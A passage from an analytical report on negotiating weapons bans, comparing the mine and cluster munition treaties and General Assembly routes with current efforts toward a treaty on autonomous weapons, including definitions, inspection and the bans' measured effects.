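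Her list should be read with some caution. Human Rights Watch helped found both campaigns, so this is partly a participant's explanation of its own success. More seriously, all three of her cases ended in a treaty. Without cases where states left a consensus body and failed to get a treaty, nobody can tell which features were necessary and which were merely present. But one can still examine what each feature stopped an unwilling state from doing.

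States had to endorse a declared goal to take part, which kept them from reopening the question of whether there should be a treaty at all. CCW delegates are still arguing about that question for autonomous weapons. Norway's Oslo Declaration fixed the treaty's legal form and date, but its reference to "unacceptable" harm left room to argue over which munitions the ban would cover. Britain and France could therefore join without first agreeing to a total ban. A declaration that spelled out a total ban might have kept them out, and one without a commitment to binding law might have let them turn the treaty into guidelines.

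Because participation required a commitment, China and Russia stayed out of both processes, and the United States stayed out of the second. Human Rights Watch treats their absence as partly an advantage, because it shifted attention to the concerns of the majority. It no doubt sped up the drafting too. But their absence is also the main objection to the method, since these states had some of the largest stocks of the weapons.

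In an open-ended negotiation, a state that prefers the status quo gains from every month of delay. The deadlines in the Ottawa and Oslo processes removed much of this advantage, because reluctant governments knew the others would finish without them. A deadline alone does little. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons also has one, at the end of 2028, but if Russia lets it pass, no treaty will be ready to open for signature.

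Neither process needed a vote, so any effect of the rule allowing votes came through delegates' expectations. Human Rights Watch, like Caughley, thinks the prospect of a vote encourages compromise. Participants may instead have agreed because they had already promised to ban the weapon and had little left to block. That explanation is fairly persuasive for the mine ban, though it doesn't account for the American requests. It is less persuasive for Dublin, where several participating states still wanted to keep their newer munitions. Under a consensus rule, any one of them could have demanded an exception in return for its agreement.

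It also mattered that a simple majority could settle procedural questions in these negotiations. Russia has repeatedly held up the agenda in the CCW before delegates reached the substance, but a state without majority support could not do that in Dublin.

**Campaigners and survivors in the negotiations.** A US negotiator complained that the mine talks were "a free for all" in which non-governmental organisations had "virtually equal status inside the delegations". In the Oslo process, campaigners spoke in plenary sessions and working groups, but in the final negotiations they could not submit formal proposals or adopt the treaty. They brought field evidence, such as the failure rates from Lebanon, that many small delegations could not have gathered. Survivors also spoke and lobbied. Their presence made it harder for delegates to treat mines and cluster munitions as a purely technical matter,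 and governments that wanted to keep the weapons had to justify doing so.

In the CCW, this access depends on whether opposing states tolerate it. In July 2022, Russia and India tried to prevent organisations from commenting on the expert group's draft report, and one organisation had to stop mid-statement. Many states defended it, and the chair let it continue. In May 2023, Russia insisted that observers leave the informal meetings, although 21 countries supported their presence.

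Both bans had governments willing to host the negotiations. A conference needs rooms, interpreters, travel money for poorer delegations, and someone to write the first draft. Members of a consensus body have to agree on much of this together, but Canada and Norway could issue invitations themselves. Other core members hosted later meetings, so no single government had to run the whole process alone.

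Canada and Norway also took a political risk as hosts, because they were allies of the United States and were organising treaties that Washington disliked. Petrova argues that the end of the Cold War had made such independence easier, because immediate threats had receded and smaller states felt less bound by great powers' wishes. Docherty's list omits this condition, which may be the one that has changed most. European governments that now rely on American help against Russia have more to lose from a quarrel over weapons than they did in 1997.

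Having a host does not guarantee a treaty. In 2016, states tried and failed to address the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities through the CCW. After a 2019 conference in Austria, Ireland offered to host negotiations outside the CCW, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*. Two experienced members of the earlier core groups were involved, but this time the goal was a political declaration rather than a treaty.

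### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took their text from a consensus body to the UN General Assembly instead of building a new process. They had a precedent in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated that treaty's text, but India blocked it there in August 1996. Australia then brought it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Petrova mistakenly lists it among the treaties that the Conference adopted.

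The vote overcame India's objection to adopting the treaty, but under a clause already in the text, the treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force. A state in a consensus body can therefore lose the final vote and still keep the treaty from taking effect, if the text requires its ratification.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 fared better and entered into force the following year. Its supporters got the text adopted less than a week after it was blocked. The preparation had taken much longer, and Project Ploughshares traces it to a 1978 Assembly resolution on regulating arms transfers. Nobel peace laureates led by Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, proposed an international code of conduct in 1997, and a draft framework convention followed in 2000. The vote came after more than another decade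 of campaigning and diplomacy.

Supporters of the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty had a complete treaty text, and the few objectors did not include the leading military powers. The five recognised nuclear powers backed the test ban. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, while Russia and China abstained. On autonomous weapons, supporters have only the expert group's agreed elements, which are some way short of a treaty, and the main objectors are the United States and Russia.

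The first of these problems could go away. If the CCW's expert group produces a full draft in 2027 and 2028 and Russia then blocks it, the draft's supporters could take it to New York. That possibility is probably the best argument for continuing to work under the weak November mandate.

However, every concession that supporters make in Geneva to win Russian agreement stays in the text unless they later take it out. To keep the Assembly route useful, they would have to draft a treaty worth adopting even if consensus fails, although this would make consensus less likely. In November they instead conceded one term after another.

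### A negotiation ordered by the General Assembly

The Assembly can also start a negotiation itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In 2010, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014, and 127 states signed a pledge to pursue the prohibition and elimination of the weapons. When the treaty's 2015 review conference ended without an agreed outcome, supporters moved to the Assembly, where 138 states voted to set up a working group. The group recommended a conference to negotiate the prohibition, and 123 states voted in 2016 to convene it.

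The conference met in New York for a week in March 2017, with 132 states attending, and for three more weeks in June and July. It adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and one state abstaining. This is the only one of Docherty's three cases in which adoption depended on the voting rule, since under consensus the Dutch objection would have blocked it.

The UN General Assembly set the goal in the resolution itself, which convened a conference to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons". States did not have to sign a declaration to take part. The nuclear-armed states could have attended and argued, though with only one vote each, but they stayed away. Negotiators therefore did not have to argue with them over the basic aim. The process took about seven months from the mandate to the finished treaty, less time than either of the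 stand-alone processes that banned mines and cluster munitions.

For autonomous weapons, an Assembly mandate has some advantages over a process run by a few governments. It brings in every UN member, including states outside the CCW. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the exclusion of several non-members from the negotiations led to a protest on the last day of talks in November, in which Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. An Assembly mandate also answers the complaint that a treaty written outside the UN lacks legitimacy, though that complaint is weaker than it might seem, because the UN secretary-general is the depositary of both the mine and cluster munition treaties and convenes their members' meetings.

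The main drawback is less access for outsiders. In 2017 campaigners and the Red Cross could attend plenary sessions but not the closed meetings that settled the final wording. Docherty regards this as a serious omission.

Supporters would also have to win a vote, not yet attempted, on a resolution ordering treaty talks in New York. Opponents have always resisted such talks, and some of the 163 states that backed the milder October resolution would surely drop out. The campaign's November count of 98 is a better starting point for estimating support, and since it covers only statements made in Geneva, there may be more support elsewhere. But states willing to negotiate in a body where Russia has a veto may not be willing to proceed without Russia.

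### How ready an exit is in December 2026

The table compares what organisers of the two bans had with what supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have now.

| Part | Mines and cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as price of entry | Brussels and Wellington declarations | Wide support for a binding text, but no pledge to negotiate one outside the CCW |
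| Deadline | End of 1997; end of 2008 | End of 2028 for the expert group's work; none for a treaty |
| Voting | Two-thirds majority available, never used | None in the CCW |
| Campaigners and survivors | Present throughout, with near-equal status | Experienced campaign; few identifiable survivors; disputed access |
| Host | Canada; Norway | No announced host |

The seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026 are the most likely core group. Austria, Ireland and Mexico helped to lead all three of the processes Docherty studied. Belgium was in the core group on mines, New Zealand in the one on cluster munitions and Brazil in the one on nuclear weapons. Only Panama is new to the role. This experience makes it more striking that they proposed to negotiate inside the CCW.

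The two states that launched the earlier bans are not among the seven. Norway did call in October for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", as Løvold reported, but it too was speaking about the CCW. Ministers and UN officials were also speaking about the CCW when they met in New York in September at a forum cosponsored by six governments and the Red Cross. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they urged states to begin negotiations at the November conference. Such a forum could have launched a separate process, or at least threatened to.

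A common goal for autonomous weapons would be harder to state in one sentence than "ban anti-personnel mines". Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. In the version Docherty describes, the prohibition covers weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The Red Cross, campaigners and some governments also want to prohibit systems that target people. An opening declaration could commit states to a binding two-tier treaty and leave the exact boundary between the tiers to the negotiations, much as the Oslo Declaration did, though participants would then have more left to settle.

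It is also hard to build the kind of survivor testimony that moved delegates in 1997. Project Ploughshares observes that states have banned most weapons only after seeing the harm they do, with blinding lasers as the main exception. Brazil told the November conference that autonomous weapons "are already in use", so the harm may no longer be hypothetical. But a person hit by a drone, unlike someone who steps on a mine, may never learn whether an operator or software chose the target.

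It is also unclear which reluctant states would follow. Bot Mutiny's summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, and China, Iran and Ukraine as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol. The account is second-hand, and its groups overlap because it also counts European and NATO states in general among the willing. If it is roughly right, Britain and France are again in the position they held on cluster munitions, and they might enter a process whose declaration left them some room to argue. China's willingness is harder to interpret, because it could still veto the result in the CCW.

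Some governments have been reluctant to negotiate outside the CCW for reasons unrelated to the method itself. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that certain CCW members privately feared an outside process would look like bad faith, since they had spent years asking the CCW to act. They have more reason to worry now because they have just agreed to two more years of work there. Human Rights Watch replies that the CCW can continue its work while states negotiate elsewhere. After states adopted the cluster munition ban in Dublin in 2008, CCW members kept discussing a weaker protocol until 2011. Small foreign ministries might still struggle to staff both processes.

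No state appears to have announced a separate process on autonomous weapons by early December 2026. Even Løvold, who wants supporters to leave the CCW, did not name a government that intended to do so. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but this complaint does not commit Brazil to any action.

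Two weeks of silence is weak evidence of what will happen. Norway announced its plan on the last day of the failed conference in 2006, but in 1996 five months passed between the CCW's amended mine protocol and Axworthy's invitation. In both cases, a government had publicly taken on the job before the CCW finished. Supporters lack this preparation now, but there is still time for a government to take on the job. Docherty said in November that states can negotiate such treaties within 15 months. If a host convened a first meeting in February 2027 and kept to the pace of the Oslo process, states would adopt a treaty in May 2028, months before the CCW's expert group has to say whether it recommends one.

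## How a prohibition is drawn narrowly

If a government did host such a process, the negotiators would have to decide which weapons to ban. The mine and cluster munition treaties are useful models. Members of both promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters wanted the stigma that a complete prohibition creates, and therefore put the exceptions that states insisted on into the definitions. The Oslo treaty, for example, bans all cluster munitions, but Article 2 defines the term so that armies may keep some weapons that most specialists would call cluster munitions.

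### What sets off a mine

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger and its effect. The definition, which Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* reproduces, covers any mine designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will disable, injure or kill someone. It does not mention size, material or lifespan, so a mine set off by a footstep is illegal whether it stays live for decades or switches itself off after a month. The CCW's amended mine protocol had instead permitted mines that met technical conditions.

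In a guide to the treaty, the ICRC calls the mines it bans "victim" actuated, unlike weapons that somebody aims and fires. The treaty therefore does not prohibit a Claymore, a small directional charge that sprays steel balls at people, if a soldier watches the target and presses the switch. It does prohibit the same device if the soldier connects it to a tripwire.

A definition based on the trigger also covers weapons that a list of prohibited models drawn up in 1997 would have missed, such as a homemade bomb with a pressure plate. The ICRC (2019) pointed out to the treaty's members that the definition does not distinguish factory-made mines from improvised ones.

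The landmine ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Many of these mines carry an anti-handling device, which detonates the mine when somebody tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person would then set off the explosion, the basic definition would class them as anti-personnel mines. The drafters therefore added that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has such a device.

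They also kept that exclusion narrow. The treaty defines an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it, as quoted in The Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*. Since the 1997 negotiations, the landmine campaign has argued that the exclusion does not protect an antivehicle mine so sensitive that a passer-by could set it off by accident. The wording supports the campaign, but a government that wants to keep sensitive mines has reason to read it more loosely.

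The exclusion of anti-vehicle mines left some civilians without the treaty's protection, since a bus or a tractor can set one off as easily as an army truck can. It also let armies keep a weapon they used against tanks.

### Five conditions for a cluster munition

The drafters of the cluster munition ban began with a broad definition and then added exclusions. The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) approved in Dublin defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes weapons that release only smoke or flares, weapons for air defence alone, and weapons that produce electronic effects. Article 2(2)(c) also excludes any munition that meets all five conditions listed there.

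Jenzen-Jones, who directs the weapons consultancy Armament Research Services, applied the definition to several modern anti-tank weapons in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021). Two of the results show how the conditions work.

| Condition | SMArt 155 (German artillery shell) | CBU-105 (American bomb) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes, 2 | No, 40 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes, 6–7 kg | No, about 3.4 kg |
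| Each detects and engages a single target object | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes |
| Status under the treaty | Permitted | Prohibited |

The SMArt shell ejects its two submunitions high above the target area. Each spins as it descends by parachute, and its infrared and radar sensors scan the ground in a narrowing spiral. If the signal matches a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug into the vehicle's roof. If it finds no match before it reaches a set height, it destroys itself. If self-destruction fails, the battery runs out and the submunition can no longer fire as intended. The treaty calls this self-deactivation.

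The American bomb works on similar principles and has similar safeguards, but it releases far more submunitions, and each is too light. A weapon must meet every condition to fall outside the ban. Russia's RBK-500 SPBE bomb has submunitions of about 17 kilograms each, but it carries fifteen of them, which is too many, so it is prohibited however good its electronics are.

Under the treaty, the five conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and to reduce the danger from submunitions that fail to explode. The limit on numbers and the single-target rule serve the first purpose, and the two electronic features serve the second.

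Experience in Lebanon had shown that one safety device was not enough. The Israeli bomblet whose failure rate embarrassed its manufacturers had a self-destruct fuze. According to *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, fewer of these bomblets failed to explode than older types, but they still contaminated the land. The guide also says electronic fuzes are preferable because manufacturers can test every circuit, whereas they can test mechanical fuzes only by sample.

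The weight limit is harder to justify on humanitarian grounds. Heavier submunitions presumably mean fewer in each shell, but the treaty already limits the number. A submunition of 3.4 kilograms is also not obviously more dangerous to civilians than one of 4.1. Whatever the drafters intended, the treaty's limits allowed the German shell and BONUS, a similar shell made in Sweden and France, but prohibited the American bomb. Germany, Sweden and France took part in the Dublin negotiations, and the United States did not.

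Arguments over a numerical limit tend to be about how to count. Each CBU-105 holds ten canisters, and each canister releases four small warheads. Textron, the manufacturer, does not regard the warheads as submunitions. If the canisters were the submunitions, the treaty would not cover the bomb, because each canister weighs 29 kilograms and the definition only includes submunitions under 20 kilograms. Jenzen-Jones rejects Textron's position because the treaty defines a submunition as something the bomb disperses and that explodes, which describes the warheads.

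A manufacturer can also design a weapon to fall just inside the limit. American proposals have included dropping a single canister with its four warheads. That weapon would still be banned, but only because each warhead is about 600 grams too light. Adding the weight would be a legitimate way to meet a design rule, though a critic could call it a loophole, because one canister with four sensor-guided warheads is a much smaller hazard than a bomb that scatters hundreds of bomblets.

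The main alternative was a maximum failure rate, which several governments in the Oslo process preferred and which seems closer to what matters. Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions, but they cannot determine a failure rate by examining a shell, because the rate depends on the height of release, the vegetation, the softness of the ground and how long the munition has been in storage.

Even a government outside the treaty can use a rule this precise. The Monitor's *United States* describes a 2017 American policy under which new cluster munitions must meet at least one of three criteria, which include a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent and not being prohibited by the Oslo treaty. In 2018 the US Army ordered 1,250 BONUS shells, which the treaty permits.

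The definition also needs to be precise because Article 9 requires members to punish violations under their own criminal law. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014), for example, has the same structure of a broad definition followed by exceptions. A court can convict an officer for using a bomb with 40 submunitions, but could hardly do so if the law banned only weapons that cause "unacceptable harm", the phrase in the Oslo Declaration.

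A total ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit submunitions that the cluster munition ban deliberately allowed. Through the single-target condition, the drafters of this humanitarian treaty made automatic target selection a condition of legality, because a submunition that searches for a tank seemed better than one that explodes wherever it lands. The SMArt submunition is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense of the term, since nobody chooses which vehicle it will hit once the gun has fired. The GICHD guide warned that such submunitions had only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though Jenzen-Jones reports that recent models do better.

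### Article 21 and operations with allies

Both treaties forbid members to help anyone else do what the treaties prohibit. The mine ban's wording, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, is especially broad and covers assistance "in any way". A ban on assistance was a problem for American allies in the Oslo process because their officers plan operations with American forces and call in American air strikes, and the United States was keeping its cluster munitions. A Dutch officer who asked for air support and got a cluster strike might have committed a crime under Dutch law.

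Article 21 of the cluster munition treaty permits members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use the weapon. According to GICHD, no earlier humanitarian or disarmament treaty had specifically addressed such cooperation. Members still may not use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves, or "expressly request" their use where the choice of munition is within a member's exclusive control.

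The Dutch officer may therefore ask for air support and let the Americans choose the bomb. Asking for a cluster bomb is illegal if the choice is the officer's alone. The law is less clear in a joint headquarters where both armies choose, because the Article 21 limit on requests does not apply there and lawyers can disagree about whether the general ban on assistance still does.

The exception comes with duties. Members must encourage non-member states to join, tell those states' governments about the treaty's obligations, and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapon. When states adopted the text, Iceland said that the exception was for "what is hoped will be a short transition period" and did not entitle members to avoid their specific obligations. That was one government's interpretation. The transition has lasted longer than hoped, and after eighteen years the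 United States has still not joined.

The rule on stockpiles has a similar gap. Members must destroy cluster munitions under their "jurisdiction and control". GICHD notes that a non-member's stocks on a member's territory may fall outside this duty, because the member does not control them. The mine ban uses different wording.

Negotiators accepted weaker obligations so that more states would join. The clause leaves an ally outside the treaty free to use cluster munitions in an operation that members support, which must weaken the stigma against them somewhat. But it does not let members keep any prohibited weapons of their own. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia all gave up their stocks, and they might well have stayed out if joining had put their military alliances at risk. I doubt a stricter treaty without them would have done more good.

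An agreement on autonomous weapons that left out the United States would probably need a similar clause, which would be harder to write. Allied forces exchange sensor data, so a member's radar might supply the information an ally's weapon uses to pick its target. When cluster bombs are used, it is fairly easy to distinguish the soldier who requests a strike from the one who chooses the munition, but for a shared targeting network, drafters would have to decide when supplying data becomes taking part in the attack.

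### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons now take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest. Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a growing consensus on this structure but not on its contents. The limits under discussion cover the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. Users might also need particular training.

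States disagree about whether they must define autonomous weapons before regulating them. India argues that without a definition, they cannot know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine reply that autonomy is a capability armed forces can add to existing weapons, and that the technology is still changing.

Bruun largely sides with the second view, based on earlier treaties. States have based prohibitions on a weapon's physical description, on a function such as a mine's trigger, on an effect such as permanent blindness, and on a use such as dropping incendiary weapons among civilians. A treaty can therefore prohibit something without first defining a class of objects. Bruun thinks functions are the most promising basis for autonomous weapons, and suggests prohibiting functions that prevent users from exercising the necessary control over targeting.

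The ICRC made a more specific proposal in 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions.

Suppose an army buys a drone that can circle for several hours, recognise armoured vehicles with a camera and trained software, and dive on one without human approval. The table shows how the ICRC's proposals would apply to four versions of this drone, all with the same airframe, camera and warhead.

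| How the army configures and uses the drone | Effects predictable enough? | Searches for people? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software, tested in similar terrain; 30 minutes over empty desert | Probably | No | Legal, with restrictions |
| The same software, several hours over a town | Doubtful | No | Disputed |
| Software that changes its own target criteria during the mission | No | No | Prohibited |
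| Fixed software with an added profile for people carrying rifles | Possibly | Yes | Prohibited |

The rule against targeting people is the clearer of the two. It presumably depends on what the system searches for. Armoured vehicles usually have people in them, so a rule that counted their occupants would prohibit nearly everything. Software that looks for motorcycles is one awkward case, because it is formally looking for vehicles, but hitting a motorcycle is hard to distinguish from attacking its rider.

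The predictability rule depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". If the drone over the town recognises tanks correctly 98 times in 100, the army's lawyers may call that sufficient, while a neighbouring state may worry that it will mistake delivery trucks for tanks. The treaty could set a percentage, but test results would vary with weather, camouflage and traffic, much as failure rates for bomblets varied with the ground they fell on. The drafters in Dublin avoided that problem by using features they could count, but nobody has yet proposed an equally simple set for predictability.

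### A function or an object

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but argued in 2020 that the mine ban was a poor model for the campaign against them. They compared that campaign with the earlier ones on mines and blinding lasers, and found that it had borrowed arguments and a treaty design that did not suit autonomous weapons.

Their central point is that autonomy is a function that almost any weapon can be given. A soldier can recognise a mine, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and the same system may have more of it when navigating than when choosing targets, or more on one day than on another. Campaigners therefore lack the clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons that helped them stigmatise mines.

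Autonomous weapons do not cause a characteristic injury. Mines tear off limbs and blinding lasers destroy eyes, but an autonomous drone wounds people just as a piloted one with the same warhead does. Rosert and Sauer warned against relying on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might make it false. They preferred the argument from human dignity, and they proposed requiring human control over weapons instead of banning a category.

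Natalie Nunn's essay for the Lieber Institute draws on two narrow weapons bans. The CCW's first protocol banned a design feature, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, rather than all fragmentation weapons. The blinding laser protocol prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, but left range-finders and other military lasers legal. Nunn concludes that rules for autonomous weapons should likewise depend on what a system may do, whatever its makers call it.

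The mine ban is a better precedent than Rosert and Sauer allow. Its drafters banned only some mines, which they distinguished by what sets the weapon off. A soldier can bring a Claymore under the ban by attaching a tripwire.

This shows that law can ban more than objects. Rosert and Sauer did not assume otherwise, since they proposed regulating a function themselves. Their comparison still identifies a practical difference. A laboratory can X-ray a fragment or measure a laser, and an investigator can find a tripwire, but the legal and illegal drones in the table differ in their software and orders.

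Events have partly borne out their advice. The two-tier approach dropped the demand for one blanket ban, and the elements that the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 include a requirement for human judgement and control. But "keep control of your weapons" is a weaker slogan than "ban landmines", and Russia already accepts the principle while insisting that each state decide how to apply it. A positive duty would need to specify what a person must know and do before an attack, or it would add little to what governments already claim to do.

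### What an inspector could observe

An inspector who opened the hypothetical drone would find a camera, a processor and a warhead, none of which shows whether a person must approve the target. A missing communications link would be informative, because nobody could approve a target after launch, but the drone might just be flying to fixed coordinates. A working link would prove very little, because the operator may be using it to approve each attack or only to watch.

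Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments would fear exposing weaknesses to an enemy if they let inspectors examine their software, and that an army could install different software after the inspectors left. It could do this across a whole fleet far faster than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring might detect the change, but they add that an innocent update just before a conflict could then make other states suspect a violation.

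States could also restrict physical characteristics, regulate behaviour that others can see, or control the chips on which AI systems run. Controls on chips make more sense for systems that need large amounts of computing power than for a drone with a modest recognition system on board. Rules on behaviour could work for autonomous ships that meet in peacetime, because other crews can watch how they manoeuvre. They would help less in a bombardment, when witnesses see an explosion but cannot tell who or what selected the target.

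Physical limits are the easiest to check. If states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could prohibit all small armed drones, regardless of autonomy. Cold War treaties did something similar when they restricted whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But such a rule would also prohibit the small piloted drones that armies now rely on, so few would accept it. A limit on flight time or warhead size would restrict armies less, but it would also allow a small autonomous weapon that hunts people for ten minutes.

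Technical limits can also become outdated. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited the omission early in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules for emerging weapons work better when they address a weapon's intended purpose than when they depend on technical details. This is sensible advice for drafters, but it makes inspection harder, because intentions are even less visible than software.

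The lack of inspections need not rule out a treaty, since neither the mine ban nor the cluster munition ban has a formal inspection regime. Both require members to report on the destruction of their stocks, and both benefit from the evidence that the weapons leave behind. An unexploded warhead of the type used in the CBU-105 was found in Yemen in 2015, and anyone could have weighed it and checked the treaty to establish that it was too light to be legal for a member of the cluster munition ban. The wreck of a drone, by contrast, might identify its maker without showing who approved the attack.

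Records could fill some of that gap. Nunn proposes that states log how their systems operate and make the logs traceable, so that investigators can examine harm to civilians. For the drone, a treaty might require a record of the software version, the target profile, the permitted area and the name of the person who authorised the attack. A government could falsify such a record or refuse to hand it over. But if the treaty required governments to keep the record and hand it over, investigators could establish a violation from a missing record without first proving what the software had done.

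## What the two bans changed among members and non-members

Neither ban has inspectors, so most of what outsiders know about the bans' effects comes from two annual reports, *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*. The campaigns that pressed for the treaties publish both reports and have an interest in showing that the bans work, but they have recorded the recent setbacks in detail. Incomplete data is a bigger problem than bias, because nobody can count every casualty in a country at war.

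Most of the mine figures in the table come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the latest edition, and from *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a clearance charity. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the total for destroyed mines, and Landmine Monitor (2025) gives the number of members that have finished clearance. The cluster munition figures come from Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's report.

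| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 (November 2026) | 112 (September 2026) |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines (to 2024) | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million submunitions (to 2026) |
| Land made safe in 2025 | 163 km² cleared | 114 km² cleared or found safe by survey, in member states |
| Members that have finished clearance | 31 (2025) | 11 (2026) |
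| States that recently used the weapon | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine (2026 edition) | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine (mid-2025 to mid-2026) |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, from all mines and unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |

The destruction of stocks is the firmest result, because an army cannot fire or sell destroyed weapons even if its government later leaves the treaty. All 42 members that declared cluster munitions have destroyed them, except for small numbers that six members keep for research and training. Germany keeps the most, with 50.

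Progress on clearance is slower. In the five years to 2026, only Bosnia and Herzegovina finished clearing its cluster munition remnants. Oman completed its mine clearance in 2025, the first member to do so since 2020, according to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). Progress is also harder to credit to the treaties, because clearance depends on a few large donors, above all the United States, which belongs to neither treaty. Some programmes stalled when the United States froze foreign aid in early 2025.

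Casualty totals are the least useful evidence about the treaties. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10 per cent more than in 2024. But the total includes victims of anti-vehicle mines and ordinary unexploded shells, which the mine ban does not cover. It also counts only recorded cases, whereas Petrova's figure of 26,000 a year for the 1990s was an estimate, so the two can't be compared to measure a decline.

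Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, both outside the mine ban. Myanmar is in a civil war, and in Syria people have been returning to mined land since the Assad government fell. MAG (2026) reported that cluster munition casualties rose by nearly 240 per cent in 2025. Of the 1,063 casualties, 946 came from attacks in Myanmar and Ukraine, which never joined the cluster munition ban. These numbers show how much harm a ban can leave untouched when the states at war are outside it, but they are weak evidence of whether it restrained its members.

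### Would members have given up the weapons anyway?

No state is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Before the ban, at least 15 countries had supplied them to at least 60 others.

However, states choose whether to join, and a government that has lost interest in a weapon has less reason to stay out. UN News (2025) reported that 18 states had stopped making cluster munitions, and that all except Argentina were now members. Another 18, none of them members, still make the weapon or reserve the right to. This division could mean that the treaty changed what states did, or that the states that joined were those that already didn't want cluster munitions.

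Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to control it. They observe that most successful bans cover weapons that were not particularly effective. If that explains the mine and cluster munition bans, the treaties mostly recorded a decision that armies had already made. Scharre and Lamberth do not draw this conclusion, and they think it too simple to say that states can never ban a useful weapon.

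To separate the two explanations statistically, a researcher would have to compare how members and non-members with similar enemies and arsenals behaved before and after the members joined. Few states are suitable for this comparison. Only 42 members ever declared cluster munitions, and armed forces rarely publish how much they value a weapon. The monitors report totals without making such a comparison, so their figures do not show what share of the destroyed stocks would have survived without a treaty.

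The negotiating record is more helpful, and gives good evidence that the ban was deep for at least four members. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia defended their newer cluster munitions throughout the Oslo process, which they probably would not have done if they had already lost interest in them. This evidence doesn't apply to the many members that owned no cluster munitions.

### How a ban could affect states outside it

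A ban might affect non-members by making the weapon embarrassing to use. In a press release, *Cluster Munition Monitor* (2025) credits stigma for the protests by Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them. This is weak evidence, because a country under attack will use whatever accusation is available, and in the same month Israel signed a contract to manufacture cluster munitions for the United States. It would be stronger evidence if a government gave up the weapon when using it would have been an advantage.

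Ukraine's conduct comes a little closer to that. Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* reports that Ukraine promised the United States in writing, during the war, not to fire American-supplied cluster rounds in urban areas where civilians lived, and that US officials said it had kept to the limits. Neither country is a member of the treaty. But the general law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Ukraine had its own reasons to keep unexploded bomblets out of its towns, so it might have made the same promise without the treaty.

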